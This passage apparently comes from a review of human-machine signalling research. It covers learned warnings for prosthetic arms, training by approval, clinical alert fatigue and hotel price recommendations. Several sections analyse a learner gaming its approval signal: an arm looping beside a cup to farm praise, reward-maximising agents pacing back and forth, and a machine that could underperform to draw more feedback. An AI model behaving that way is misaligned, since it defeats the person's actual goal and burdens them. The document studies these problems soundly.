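Pilarski and colleagues tested this kind of signal in a simulated winter clearing called the Frost Hollow. A learner moves among seven places in a row. It gains half a unit of heat for each step it spends in the sunbeam in the middle, and six units earn it a point. A gust of wind removes all its heat unless it has reached one of the two ends, each three steps from the middle.

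Collecting six units takes twelve steps, which is longer than any calm spell in the main tests, so the learner has to shelter from at least one gust on the way to each point. It observes its position, its heat, the wind and its partner's signal, but it can't track time. The partner can track time but can't move.

The researchers ran 30 simulations for each combination of partner and wind pattern, and each simulation had 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Learners without a partner earned no reward. Learners with most of the signalling partners came close to the scores of learners whose partner had direct access to the time of the next gust.

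In the regular cycle, the highest possible score is 50 points per episode, or one point for every two gusts. The best plan is to obey one warning and ignore the next. A learner that starts a calm spell in the sun can collect three units before the warning and then shelter. After the gust it returns, collects the other three units, and exchanges all six for a point just as the next gust arrives, so it has no units left to lose. A learner that obeyed every warning, instead of treating it as information, would get only four steps in the sun per cycle and earn about 33 points.

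*Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* (Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues, 2022), a shorter paper on the same experiments, reports that the partner's predictions became accurate in fewer than 500 steps, or about 50 gusts. The learner started earning points only after 200 to 600 episodes and needed about 600 to approach its final score. Since each step represents about half a second, the partner learned in roughly four minutes and the learner in about 83 hours. A person who already understands wind and shelter should need much less time than the learner did.

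The partner's predictions didn't have to be accurate, because a receiver can work out what a signal means as long as it varies with something the receiver needs to know. One kind of partner couldn't count steps, so it kept a single prediction for all times, and its countdown rose as the gust approached instead of falling. When the partner learned quickly, this prediction still crossed the threshold regularly enough for the learner to use the signal, but when the partner learned slowly, the learner earned almost nothing.

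In an easier version, where a point took only four units of heat, perfect warnings lowered the learner's score, even in the last 1,000 episodes. The learner could now earn a point within a single calm spell by staying in the sun, and it learned to do this without a partner. In equilibrium theory, a message that doesn't itself affect rewards can't hurt the receiver, who can always ignore it, but this learner had to learn to ignore it. It kept separate estimates for situations with and without the signal, so it had twice as many to learn.

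### One person in virtual reality

Pilarski and colleagues then recreated the clearing in virtual reality. Pandemic restrictions prevented them from recruiting volunteers, so the only participant was a member of the research team. He knew how the signalling partners worked, but the team hid from him which one he had in each trial. He completed ten sessions of nine five-minute trials, a third of them without a partner.

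The wind came about every 20 seconds, and earning a point took nearly 27 seconds in the sun. The machine partner warned him by vibrating the controller in his right hand. The partner had learned nothing at the start of each trial, so he had to decide how much to rely on it while it was still learning.

He had two kinds of partner. One divided the time since the last gust into half-second slots. The other used slots that became longer as time passed, which made its predictions less precise but quicker to learn. He needed about 0.9 seconds to walk out of the wind's reach. When gusts came at fixed intervals, the partner with lengthening slots gave him that much warning after two gusts, while the one with half-second slots took six or seven.

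He relied more on the signals that were good early on. With the coarse timer, he nearly always waited for the buzz before leaving the sun. When the intervals were fixed, he did this from the second or third gust. With the fine timer at fixed intervals, he relied on his own counting throughout. When the intervals varied, he eventually moved after the signals with either timer, but sooner with the coarse one. The fine timer's predictions were more accurate in the end, but by then he had found another way to do the task.

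The signals did not significantly improve his score. At fixed intervals, he spent less time in the wind with either partner than alone. At random intervals, he spent less time in the wind only with the coarse timer, but he also spent less time in the sun, which cancelled the benefit. He wrote in his notes that counting was tiring and that a partner he trusted let his mind wander, a benefit the score doesn't measure.

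He also used the buzz in ways its designers hadn't planned. When it came too late to act on, he compared it with his own count. When his heat was nearly full, he sometimes stayed in the sun after the buzz and gambled on finishing before the wind came. Of the 14 points he collected between a warning and a gust, 13 came with the coarse timer. That may show trust, but the coarse timer also gave him more time to collect them.

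The study had only one participant, who helped to design it, so these results can only suggest what to look for in other participants. They do fit the part of the argument for mutual gain that concerns the receiver, because the participant paid attention to a signal once it helped him and otherwise did without it.

### Feeling for a wall without touching it

The group's earlier experiment used a real robot arm and people from outside the team. In *Using Learned Predictions as Feedback to Improve Control and Communication*, Parker, Edwards and Pilarski (2014) asked five people without amputations to move the arm from side to side inside a box 27 centimetres wide. The participants had to approach each wall as closely as possible without hitting it. A mannequin held the arm, and the participants steered the arm with a joystick. They wore blindfolds and listened to music loud enough to hide the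 sound of the arm tapping the walls.

Each person first practised for five minutes by pushing the arm against the walls, while the machine learned to predict the load on its shoulder motor. Three five-minute tests followed. In the first, the person received no feedback. In the second, a motor on their sleeve vibrated when the load showed that the arm was pressing against a wall. In the third, it vibrated when the machine predicted a high load. The discount was 0.92 and the machine updated its prediction 20 times a second, so each prediction covered about 1/(1 − 0.92) = 12.5 steps, or 0.6 seconds.

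The measure of success was the load on the motor, which rises when the arm hits a wall. Parker, Edwards and Pilarski (2019) later analysed the five-person experiment in more detail in *Exploring the Impact of Machine-Learned Predictions on Feedback from an Artificial Limb*. The average load was significantly lower with predictive feedback than with contact feedback (p = 0.038) or no feedback (p = 0.031). Contact feedback was not significantly better than none.

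A buzz on contact is accurate, but it comes too late to prevent the contact. An accurate signal is valuable to the receiver only if the receiver has time to act on it.

Everyone took the three tests in the same order, with predictive feedback last, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Results were no better on the second test than on the first, which is some evidence against this, but with only five people a moderate improvement could have gone undetected.

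### Warnings that destroy their own evidence

The machine in this experiment stopped learning once the practice period ended. Parker and colleagues explained in 2019 that continued learning would have made it gradually "forget" the wall. When the person heeds a warning, the arm doesn't touch the wall, so a machine that is still learning lowers its prediction of contact.

Suppose the prediction beside the wall is 600, the threshold is 400, and each approach without contact lowers the prediction by a tenth. After four successful warnings, the prediction has fallen to 600 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 394. The machine therefore gives no warning on the fifth approach, so the arm hits the wall and the machine learns about the wall again.

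Useful communication can fail in a way that the argument for mutual gain doesn't mention. The person benefits from every warning and responds correctly, but the correct response removes the evidence that keeps the warnings going.

In *Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control*, Parker, Dawson and Pilarski (2023) expected off-policy learning to solve the problem. This method lets a machine learn what would happen under one kind of behaviour while it observes another, so in principle it could learn what would happen if the arm kept moving towards the wall, even though the person always turned back. They tested this with an automatic controller that reversed the arm whenever it received a signal, and gave each method five trials of 50 back-and-forth movements. The off-policy method learned quickly, but the arm kept hitting the walls, more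 often than it did with the better of two ordinary methods.

A simpler change worked much better. The machine divided the arm's range into narrow zones and kept a prediction for each. It still updated the prediction for the zone the arm was in, but based its warning on the prediction for a zone further ahead. The arm then turned back before it entered the zone that had triggered the warning, so the prediction for that zone stayed high. Looking one zone ahead still allowed occasional contacts because the arm's stopping point drifted slightly, but looking two zones ahead let the automatic controller avoid them.

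One person then tried the system, facing away from the arm and listening for a warning sound. Two zones weren't enough, probably because the sound started too late for the person to react in time. With four zones, the prediction stayed high, and the arm touched the wall only once in 50 movements in the trial that Parker and colleagues show in detail. The best look-ahead therefore depends on the receiver as well as the wall, and the designers had to find it by hand for this person.

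### An arm that suggests its next joint

The group also tested the learning arm described earlier, which predicts the joint its user will want next. The arm puts that joint first in its list in adaptive switching and selects it automatically in autonomous switching.

Suppose an arm has four joints, and a person controlling one of them is equally likely to want any of the other three next. With a fixed list, the person needs one, two or three switching signals to reach the right joint, or two on average. If an adaptive arm puts the right joint first 80% of the time, and otherwise second or third with equal probability, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3 signals. An arm that switches by itself needs no signal when it picks the right joint, but when it picks the wrong one, the person has to undo the switch.

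Mathewson and colleagues describe 2015 and 2016 experiments on both methods by Ann Edwards and colleagues. Adaptive switching reduced the number of switches and the total time people took to finish a task. Autonomous switching reduced the number of manual switches. The charts in this account are approximate illustrations, so they are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

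Experienced users gained more than beginners. They tended to act in ways that helped the arm learn its predictions faster. People also came to anticipate the automatic switches and often started moving the next joint before they heard the sound that announced the switch. They reported more trust in the arm as they became familiar with it, and seemed to monitor it less in parts of the task where its predictions were almost always right.

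This is more of a two-way exchange than the collision warnings, because the person's choices teach the arm and the arm's suggestions influence the person's next choice. It also carries the opposite risk, since accepting a suggestion makes the prediction behind it look right, whereas heeding a collision warning makes the prediction behind it look wrong. If people accept a suggestion because it is good enough, the arm will record it as what they wanted and suggest it again. A fall in manual switches could therefore mean either that the arm has learned its user's preferences or that the user has settled for what the arm suggests.

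### People who kept using a poor warning

*Learning to Partner* (Parker, 2024), a doctoral thesis, describes a later, larger experiment in which some participants received a signal that was still being learned. Sixteen people wore a robot hand that they controlled with their muscles and used it to move flexible cups across a table. A sound played when they crushed a cup. A second trial added a warning sound. For eight people, the warning depended directly on the load on the hand's motor, and for the other eight, it depended on a learned prediction of that load. The learning machine started with no knowledge, so at first it gave no warning of a crush. Everyone also had to crush a cup on purpose in about one movement in five, which gave the machine regular examples to learn from.

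The direct warning reduced the number of crushed cups much more than the learned one, and people who had it also completed the movements faster. Parker had expected people to distrust a warning that failed at the start, but most of them noticed the early failures, didn't dwell on them, and talked about how the warnings had improved. They didn't seem to notice that the learned warnings had barely helped them avoid crushing cups.

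One person with the direct warning misjudged it in the other direction. They didn't recall any warning without a crush, although this had happened in 7 out of 13 cases. This participant had also struggled to make the hand open, and Parker suggests that frustration with the controls affected their view of everything else.

Receivers can abandon useless signals only if they can tell which ones are useless. The participants had two trials with the hand, and the novelty of a machine that adapts may have kept them interested. With longer use they may become less patient, just as hospital staff learn to ignore some alerts. But the experiment shows that a person's opinion of a signal can be better or worse than its measured effect justifies, so opinions are a poor substitute for performance data.

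Many participants also used the warning to learn how hard they could grip, and then tried to stop before it sounded. Its design suggests a different use, in which the person closes the hand until they hear the warning. A person may therefore stop responding to a signal because they have already learned what they needed from it.

### The sender has nothing to gain

None of these signalling machines had a reward that depended on the person's response. They learned to reduce their prediction errors and signalled according to a fixed rule. In the virtual-reality experiment, as Pilarski and colleagues point out, the machine's learning didn't depend on the participant's actions. It would have buzzed in the same way if he had ignored it for all ten sessions. With the collision warnings, the person's response did affect what the machine learned, but a good response weakened the signal.

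The experiments therefore test only whether a receiver uses signals that help it. They can't test whether a sender that gains nothing will stop signalling, or whether a sender that varies its signals will find ones that help both sides. The designers searched for such signals themselves when they chose the thresholds, the discounts and the number of zones to look ahead.

The countdown example shows what a machine would face if it had to choose its own threshold. Suppose the wind follows the regular cycle, and the receiver leaves the sun at the first buzz and returns after every gust.

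| Threshold | Steps in the sun per cycle | Escapes the wind | Points per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | No | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | Yes | 33 |
| 4 | 3 | Yes | 25 |
| 5 | 2 | Yes | 17 |
| 6 | 1 | Yes | 8 |

A machine that shared the receiver's points could start at 6 and improve one step at a time until it reached 3. It would then try 2, and the receiver would lose all its heat. A person who had come to trust the warnings might not forgive this, which could damage the cooperation that the machine's search depends on.

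A machine rewarded only for getting the receiver out of the wind would get the same reward at every threshold from 3 to 6, so it would have no incentive to choose the one that suits the receiver best. A small penalty for each step of buzzing would benefit the receiver, because the machine would then choose 3, the threshold that gives the shortest effective warning.

Parker and colleagues proposed an experiment of this kind in 2019. The machine would adjust its threshold, or how far ahead it predicted, according to the user's approval or disapproval. Pilarski and colleagues also suggest that machines could adapt the threshold during use. They mention an earlier virtual-reality study in which the machine learned when and how to make its signals available to a person, though designers still fixed the rule that turned its predictions into sounds. The 2023 experiment made the warnings last longer,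 and the 2024 experiment showed how people react while a machine is learning, but the machine's reward didn't depend on the person's response in either experiment.

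## Experiments in which a person trains a machine with approval

The machines in the last section sent their warnings whether or not anyone used them. But a director who trains a machine by approving or disapproving of what it does has a reason to change signals that fail, because they get a more useful machine if the signals work and waste effort if they don't. Researchers have studied this kind of training with virtual dogs, simulated robots and robot arms.

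### From a button to a shared shorthand

Pilarski and colleagues imagine a partnership that starts with bare approval and develops in four stages.

1. The director can only approve or disapprove. No other signal has an agreed meaning.
2. The machine learns which facial expressions, gestures and tones of voice tend to go with approval. It can then estimate from a smile how well it is doing, so the director no longer has to reward every good movement.
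3. The director uses these learned values to teach simple commands, such as pointing or switching between the arm's functions.
4. The two build shorthand out of the commands, so that one short signal can stand for a long instruction.

If a shorthand replaces four commands with one and takes 30 signals to teach, it saves three signals per use, and after ten uses it has saved as many signals as it took to teach.

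Researchers have demonstrated the first stage many times, including with robot arms that people control through their muscles. For the second, Pilarski and colleagues cite a 2016 method called face valuing, in which a machine learns values from a person's face. One difficulty is that people also frown at things unrelated to the machine. Some commercial arms obey taught commands, as in the third stage, but wearers teach these commands by demonstrating each muscle pattern in a training session, without first training the arm with approval. Pilarski and colleagues give no example of a partnership that has completed all four stages, and Mathewson and colleagues later called the progression "hypothetical".

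### Two ways to interpret a button press

The first stage is an example of what Knox and Stone call the interactive shaping problem. A machine acts, a person watches and gives feedback, and the machine has to learn the best behaviour it can from that feedback. "Best" can mean doing the task well or collecting the most approval, and these can lead to different behaviour.

One approach treats approval as a reward for the machine to maximise. Knox and Stone ran six experiments on learning from such rewards. They examined how positive trainers' rewards are and how heavily the machine discounts later rewards.

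The other approach treats approval as evidence about what the director wants. It fits the assistance games that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, in which the person and the machine receive the same reward but only the person knows what earns it. A button press is useful to the machine only because it helps the machine work out the person's goal, θ. Because the machine has no private goal, such as keeping its motors cool, anything that benefits the person benefits the machine by definition.

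Suppose a person wants a robot arm to pick up a cup, and the arm is one step away from it. The person approves of every move towards the cup and disapproves of every move away. Approval is worth 1 and disapproval −0.5, and the task ends when the arm grasps the cup. The arm discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

An arm that maximises approval compares two plans. Grasping the cup earns 1, and then the rewards stop. Backing away and returning earns −0.5 and then 1, which is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4. The arm can repeat this every two steps, for a total of

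0.4 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.4/(1 − 0.81) = 2.1

So the arm moves back and forth beside the cup and never picks it up.

Now suppose the arm treats each press as evidence. It starts with a 50% probability that the person wants it to move forward rather than back, and uses a 90% probability that the person presses the correct button. One approval for moving forward raises the probability that forward is right to 90%. One disapproval for moving back then raises it to almost 99%. The arm moves forward and grasps the cup instead of collecting more approvals, which would give it almost no new information.

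The first arm gains from the exchange, but the person has to keep signalling and doesn't get the cup. The person could fix this by making disapproval subtract more than 0.71 from the arm's reward, or by making approval for the grasp itself worth more than 2.1. A designer could also make the arm more short-sighted, since grasping becomes the better plan when the discount factor is below about 0.82. But approval that comes only at the end of a long task gives a short-sighted arm little incentive. At a discount factor of 0.8, an approval ten steps away is worth only 0.11.

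### How people use reward and punishment

Loops like this are a problem only if people create them. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether they do. Participants had to teach virtual dogs to cross a garden of nine tiles by walking four steps along a path and into a house, without stepping on the flowerbeds. After each step, the participants gave feedback on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding, nothing and praise, to a few treats.

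In the first experiment, each participant judged 24 steps, each by a different dog. Ho and colleagues then checked whether a dog could collect more reward than punishment by walking in a circle. They asked the participants how much a scolding matters to a dog, rather than guessing. For example, 32 of the 39 thought that a dog would prefer two scoldings and three praises to nothing. Based on each participant's own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that gave a dog more reward than punishment.

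The type of feedback made little difference. In a follow-up, 36 of 40 people who could use only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, created these loops, as did 35 of 40 who could use only praise and scolding.

In the first experiment, 15 people roughly used approval to mark the correct step, but another 16 approved of any step onto a path tile, even one in the wrong direction. For those 16, approval seemed to mean that a tile was allowed. A machine that treated their approval as a sign of a correct step would misinterpret it.

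People might stop creating loops once a dog has learned the task, so the second set of experiments used a single dog that improved over several simulated days, whatever the participants did. Near the end, it walked a six-step loop. After two days of perfect behaviour, participants still gave this loop an average total of 0.67, with each step scored from −1 to 1. After seven perfect days the total was 0.19, which wasn't clearly different from zero. Participants had reduced their praise for the steps along the path but hadn't stopped giving it.

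The third set is the most relevant to Pilarski and colleagues' advice to vary signals until both sides gain, because the learners responded to the feedback and the participants could see when their teaching failed. Three studies of 180 people each used six learning algorithms, four that maximised reward and two that treated feedback as evidence about which actions were correct. Participants had ten simulated days of up to ten steps each, and were told that their bonus depended on how well the learner performed afterwards.

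All the learners learned to stay mostly on the path. Participants also taught the two evidence-based learners to enter the house, but the reward maximisers tended to walk back and forth to collect more praise. The better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the worse it generally did at the task. Participants didn't reduce their praise for the intermediate steps in response, and in one of the studies they gave more of it to the maximisers that planned ahead than to those that relied on trial and error.

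In simulations, a teacher that punished wrong turns and gave a reward only for entering the house by the path taught all six algorithms. Most participants didn't find this better method within ten short sessions, even though they could see the learner failing and had a financial reason to change their signals.

The participants may have been relying on what they know about dogs, although the third study replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy and found much the same. Still, people might adjust more readily to a machine that showed how it interpreted their feedback. *Punishment*, by Sarin, Ho and colleagues, provides further evidence that people think of such feedback as a message. It found that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval without imposing a cost to work as well as one that imposes a cost.

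It is probably easier to design a machine that interprets approval as most people intend it than to retrain its users. Such a design moves some of the work of adapting from the users to the machine.

### What a trainer's silence means

Pressing a button takes effort, so directors often don't respond. Silence can carry information, as it did when a robotic arm sounded a tone only when its motors were hot, but the meaning of a director's silence depends on that person's habits.

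*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) models these habits. In the model, the trainer judges whether an action was right, sometimes mistakenly, and then either gives feedback or stays silent. The model has one probability of silence after an action the trainer thinks is right and another after an action the trainer thinks is wrong.

Suppose an arm tries one of four grips. Only one is right, and each is equally likely to be that one. The person misjudges one grip in ten. The table shows how likely the grip the arm tried is to be right if the person says nothing.

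| The person's habit | Silent after a grip they judge right | Silent after a grip they judge wrong | Chance the grip was right, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly approves | 10% | 90% | 7% |
| Approves and disapproves equally often | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Mostly disapproves | 90% | 10% | 60% |

An explicit disapproval would lower the chance to 4% whatever the person's habit. Silence from someone who mostly approves is therefore nearly as informative as a disapproval, and saves them a button press. But an arm that wrongly assumed this person mostly disapproved would interpret the silence as encouragement.

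The machine can work out the person's habit from cases where explicit feedback has already shown it the right action. If the person usually said nothing after known mistakes, their silence elsewhere probably means a mistake too. Loftin and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm and tested it online. Trainers used reward, punishment or no response to teach a virtual dog to chase away rats that approached from 12 directions. Algorithms that took the trainer's habits into account needed less feedback than ones that treated feedback as a number to maximise.

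Trainers' feedback habits differed a lot between groups. In two studies with volunteers, trainers followed a reward-focused strategy in 125 of 227 sessions, giving feedback after most correct actions but after fewer than half of the mistakes. In 93 sessions they usually responded to both. They focused on punishment in six sessions and rarely gave any feedback in the other three.

Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk behaved differently. In 446 of the 519 sessions (86%) in the three studies that varied the learner's appearance, the worker usually responded to both correct and incorrect actions. This share was between 83% and 88% whether the learner appeared as a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow, although Loftin and colleagues had expected people to be less willing to punish the dog.

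The volunteers included members of online dog-training communities, one of them devoted to training with rewards. The paid workers could earn a bonus if the learner reached 90% accuracy, which may have encouraged them to give more feedback. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but it suggests that a designer shouldn't fix the meaning of silence in advance. For example, a maker that tested an arm on paid workers could set it to ignore silence, then sell it to people whose silence usually means "no".

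### Approval that changes as the machine improves

A person's habits may also change while they are teaching. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that whether trainers approve of an action depends partly on how the learner currently behaves. Many earlier methods had assumed that approval depended only on the behaviour the trainer wanted to teach.

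One model treats feedback as a measure of how much better an action is than what the learner usually does. Suppose a robot arm holds on to a cup 40% of the time, and it tries a grip that works 60% of the time. The grip is 20 percentage points better than usual, so the person approves. Once the arm has improved to 80%, the same grip is 20 points worse than usual, and the person disapproves. A machine that took both responses as fixed judgements of the grip would average them and conclude that the person doesn't care about it.

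This model also predicts that approval will fade as the machine improves, because a good movement is no longer better than usual once the machine makes it routinely. The participants who gradually praised their dog less fit this pattern, although they may also have been saving effort. In either case, a machine that maximises approval will treat the fading as a loss of reward. If it values a movement at 1, counts silence as 0, and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward, ten silent responses reduce the value to 0.35. So when the director stops commenting because the lesson seems finished, the machine starts to unlearn it. The collision warnings in the last section had a similar problem, because heeding them removed the evidence that sustained them.

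Loftin and colleagues describe an earlier study in which trainers gave less feedback over time but could give more if the learner made mistakes. A machine could therefore get more information from its director by performing worse, but this would burden the director with both the mistakes and the extra button presses.

A director can convey at most 1 bit of information by choosing between two buttons, and at most 3.3 bits by giving a rating out of ten. *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (2023) compared the two kinds of feedback with 90 people who watched a robot reach for a button and press it. People were inconsistent with both, even on this simple task, but the study found that ratings could still improve learning if the machine handled them properly. Loftin and colleagues chose to ignore the strength of feedback, partly because a strong response may only show that the trainer is frustrated.

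### Controlling an arm while judging it

The trainers in these studies only had to watch and respond, but someone wearing a prosthetic arm also has to control it. In *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2016) studied control and feedback together using a small humanoid robot. The robot's right elbow bent and straightened in a fixed rhythm, and a learning algorithm had to make the left elbow copy it.

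The only participant was a healthy 28-year-old man. He flexed and relaxed his wrist in time with the robot's movements, and an armband measured his muscle activity. The algorithm used this signal and the angle of the left elbow to choose each movement. He also pressed keys worth 1 for approval and −0.5 for disapproval, the same values as in the cup example. The algorithm chose about 33 movements a second for 40,000 steps, or roughly 20 minutes.

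Mathewson and Pilarski compared four sources of reward:

- a fixed task reward of 1 when the elbow was close enough to its target and −0.5 otherwise;
- a graded task reward, in which the penalty grew with the error;
- the participant's approval alone;
- the fixed task reward plus the participant's approval.

Approval alone led to the largest errors. In simulation, the fixed reward did worse than the graded one, and adding approval to the fixed reward reduced the error. Approval may therefore help most when the designers' own reward is crude. The comparison had only one participant, so it is weak evidence of how other people would do.

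Timing may explain some of the poor result for approval alone. The algorithm was meant to spread each key press over the movements that followed, but the rule Mathewson and Pilarski give reduces a press worth 1 to 0.01 at the next step, 30 milliseconds later. In a later study, people took about 0.66 seconds, or about 20 steps, to react to the robot. By the time someone had judged a movement and pressed a key, the robot was already making a different movement. Mathewson and Pilarski also suggest inconsistent feedback and errors in their timing rule as causes.

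They report that controlling the arm and judging it at the same time was mentally demanding and made it hard to stay focused, but they didn't measure this. Their follow-up, *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2017), had 13 participants. In random order, each participant controlled the robot without giving feedback, gave feedback while a computer simulated the muscle signal, and did both at once. Each run lasted about five minutes.

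The robot's final error and the quality of the muscle signals didn't differ significantly between the three conditions, and the number of key presses didn't differ significantly between the two conditions with feedback. People tended to press less when they were also controlling the robot, and they pressed less while the joint was moving between its two positions. Some people's results got worse when they did both tasks, and several said it was difficult to concentrate on both. With 13 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

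The number of key presses also varied widely. Some people pressed more than 400 times, which is more than once a second, and they tended to get better results. But the robot learned the task about as well when nobody gave feedback, because a graded task reward already gave it a measure of its error at every step. The presses took effort and could add little. The participants presumably kept pressing because the researchers had asked them to, so the study can't show whether people would keep giving approval by choice.

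Mathewson and colleagues later wrote that earlier research had shown that giving a machine more agency increases the mental demands on the person. These two studies suggest the same, but their evidence is mainly the comments of a few people. The question matters because a director who must choose between moving the arm and teaching it will probably move it.

### When a question is worth the interruption

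Mathewson and Pilarski argue in the 2017 study that a person shouldn't have to send signals that are of no use to the machine. They suggest giving the person a limited budget of feedback, which might also reduce fatigue. Alternatively, the machine could request feedback only when necessary, but it would then have to decide when a question is worth the person's effort.

Suppose a robot arm's guess about which of two grips a person wants has a 90% chance of being right. The right grip is worth 1 to the person and the wrong one 0. If the arm asks, the person's answer always identifies the right grip, but answering takes effort that subtracts 0.2 from the person's gain. Over 100 grips, the person gains 90 on average if the arm never asks and 100 − 20 = 80 if it always asks.

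If the arm's reward counts only correct grips, it will always ask. It earns 100 instead of 90, and the person ends up 10 worse off. The arm and the person both want the right grip, but they disagree about how much to spend on finding it. If the arm's reward includes the cost c of answering, it asks only when

p < 1 − c

where p is how sure it is of its best guess. With a cost of 0.2, it asks only when it is less than 80% sure.

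This rule leaves out the answer's value for later grips. If one answer settles the right choice for n similar grips, including the current one, it is worth n × (1 − p). At 90% certainty, the question is worth asking if n is at least three. Frequent questions can therefore make sense when someone first gets an arm, even if the same questions would be a nuisance a year later.

A question can be useless if the person sometimes answers it wrongly. Suppose the person presses the wrong button one time in ten, and the arm already assigns a 90% probability to their wanting the first grip. If they answer "second", the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and each grip is now 50% likely. If they answer "first", the arm does what it would have done anyway. Neither answer gives the arm a good reason to change its choice, so it shouldn't ask if asking has any downside.

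The timing of a question also affects how much it burdens the person. Participants in the 2017 study gave most of their feedback while the joint was steady, so a question would probably disturb them least when the arm is still. The burden also differs between people, and the arm can't measure it directly. An unanswered question might mean that the person is busy, didn't notice it, or thinks the answer is obvious.

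In an assistance game, the machine has a reason to ask questions because it doesn't know the reward it is trying to earn. It has a reason to limit its questions only if its designers include the person's effort in the shared reward. A machine that maximises approval accounts for that effort only if the person disapproves of unnecessary questions, which takes another button press.

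## Evidence from systems in everyday use

Participants in an experiment may keep listening or giving feedback just because a researcher asked them to. Doctors, hotel managers and people who use chat assistants don't have that reason, so records of what they do can show whether people keep using a signal by choice. The records rarely show why people act as they do. For example, a doctor who dismisses a warning may have stopped paying attention to warnings, or may have read it carefully and disagreed.

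### Clinicians who dismiss warnings

Prescribing software warns clinicians about risky orders, such as two drugs that can harm a patient when taken together. The clinician can change the order or override the alert by dismissing it and proceeding. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drug combinations and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts, with rates in individual studies from 55.4% to 95.7%.

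The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who get too many irrelevant alerts start to ignore the relevant ones too. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit after enough false alarms, so that clinicians miss alerts that could have prevented harm. Pilarski and colleagues expected receivers to ignore signals that don't further their goals, but clinicians with alert fatigue also ignore useful ones.

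Suppose 5 alerts in 100 are useful, and the clinician can't tell which without reading them. Reading an alert takes 1 unit of effort, dismissing it unread takes 0.1, and acting on a useful one is worth 10. Reading all 100 alerts takes 100 units and gains 50, so the clinician does better to dismiss them all. Dismissing them still takes 10 units, so the clinician would be better off without the software. Messages in equilibrium theory take no effort to ignore, but alerts that interrupt people do. If the hospital removed 70 of the useless alerts, reading the other 30 would take 30 units and gain 50, and the clinician would have a reason to start reading them again.

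A high override rate doesn't prove that this has happened. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate, the patient is a known exception, or the order is justified. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. The reasons clinicians entered did little to show which overrides were appropriate, since a clinician could enter a common one such as "Will monitor" after reading the alert carefully or out of fatigue.

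Clinicians can be selective about which alerts they accept. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that they accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts about painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken this kind of painkiller before, but the figures imply that they overrode only 37 of the other 949, or about 4%. This difference shows that clinicians weren't dismissing every alert unread, although they may have paid less attention when renewing a familiar drug.

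Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined a measure of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, which would distinguish clinicians who have stopped paying attention to alerts from those who never found them useful. Acceptance of the painkiller alerts was 60% in both 2020 and 2024, so there is no sign of such a fall, though accepting an alert isn't always the appropriate response.

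### What changed when hospitals removed alerts

A better test is to remove the uninformative alerts and see what clinicians do. In a trial between September 2018 and September 2019, nine intensive care units in the Netherlands switched, in random order, to software that warned only about drug combinations that pose a high risk in intensive care. Patients treated before the switch received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 doses, and those treated after it received 26.2. After adjusting for differences between units and patients, the researchers estimated a reduction of 12%, with a plausible range of 5% to 18%.

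Because the order was random, this is much better evidence of cause than any override rate. But four of the nine units had no alerts about drug combinations before the trial, so the switch added alerts there. The overall result therefore combines the effects of removing useless alerts and adding useful ones.

The trial also counted risky drug combinations rather than harm to patients. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review measured clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, which searched for studies up to the end of 2024, reports that the effect of such software on patients is unproven. Better alerts can change what clinicians do, but it is less clear how much anyone benefits.

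Making alerts less intrusive can also make them less effective. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians responded much more to reminders that interrupted them than to those that didn't. Postponing a reminder saved them no time, partly because it came back later. The study advised against switching off the interruptions and suggested longer gaps between reminders or a limit of two or three per visit.

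Like the robot arm's collision warnings, alert software that follows fixed rules has no reward that depends on how clinicians respond. An alert that they override therefore keeps appearing until someone at the hospital notices and removes it.

### Hotel managers and recommended prices

The designers of an alert and the clinician who reads it usually want the same thing for the patient. By contrast, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied advice from a company whose interests differ slightly from its clients'. Nine hotels, mostly at resorts, paid the company a fixed fee for recommended room prices. Each day, a manager could leave a price alone, accept the recommendation with one click, or open another screen and type in a different price.

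The company and the hotels both benefit from higher hotel profits, because the company advertises its clients' results to win new business. But changing a price takes up the manager's time and adds no work for the algorithm, so the company wants prices to change more often than the manager does.

The company supplied almost six million daily records covering about 14 months and 60,000 bookings. Each record gives the actual and recommended price of one type of room for one arrival date. The main analysis used about two million records in which the price had initially matched the recommendation.

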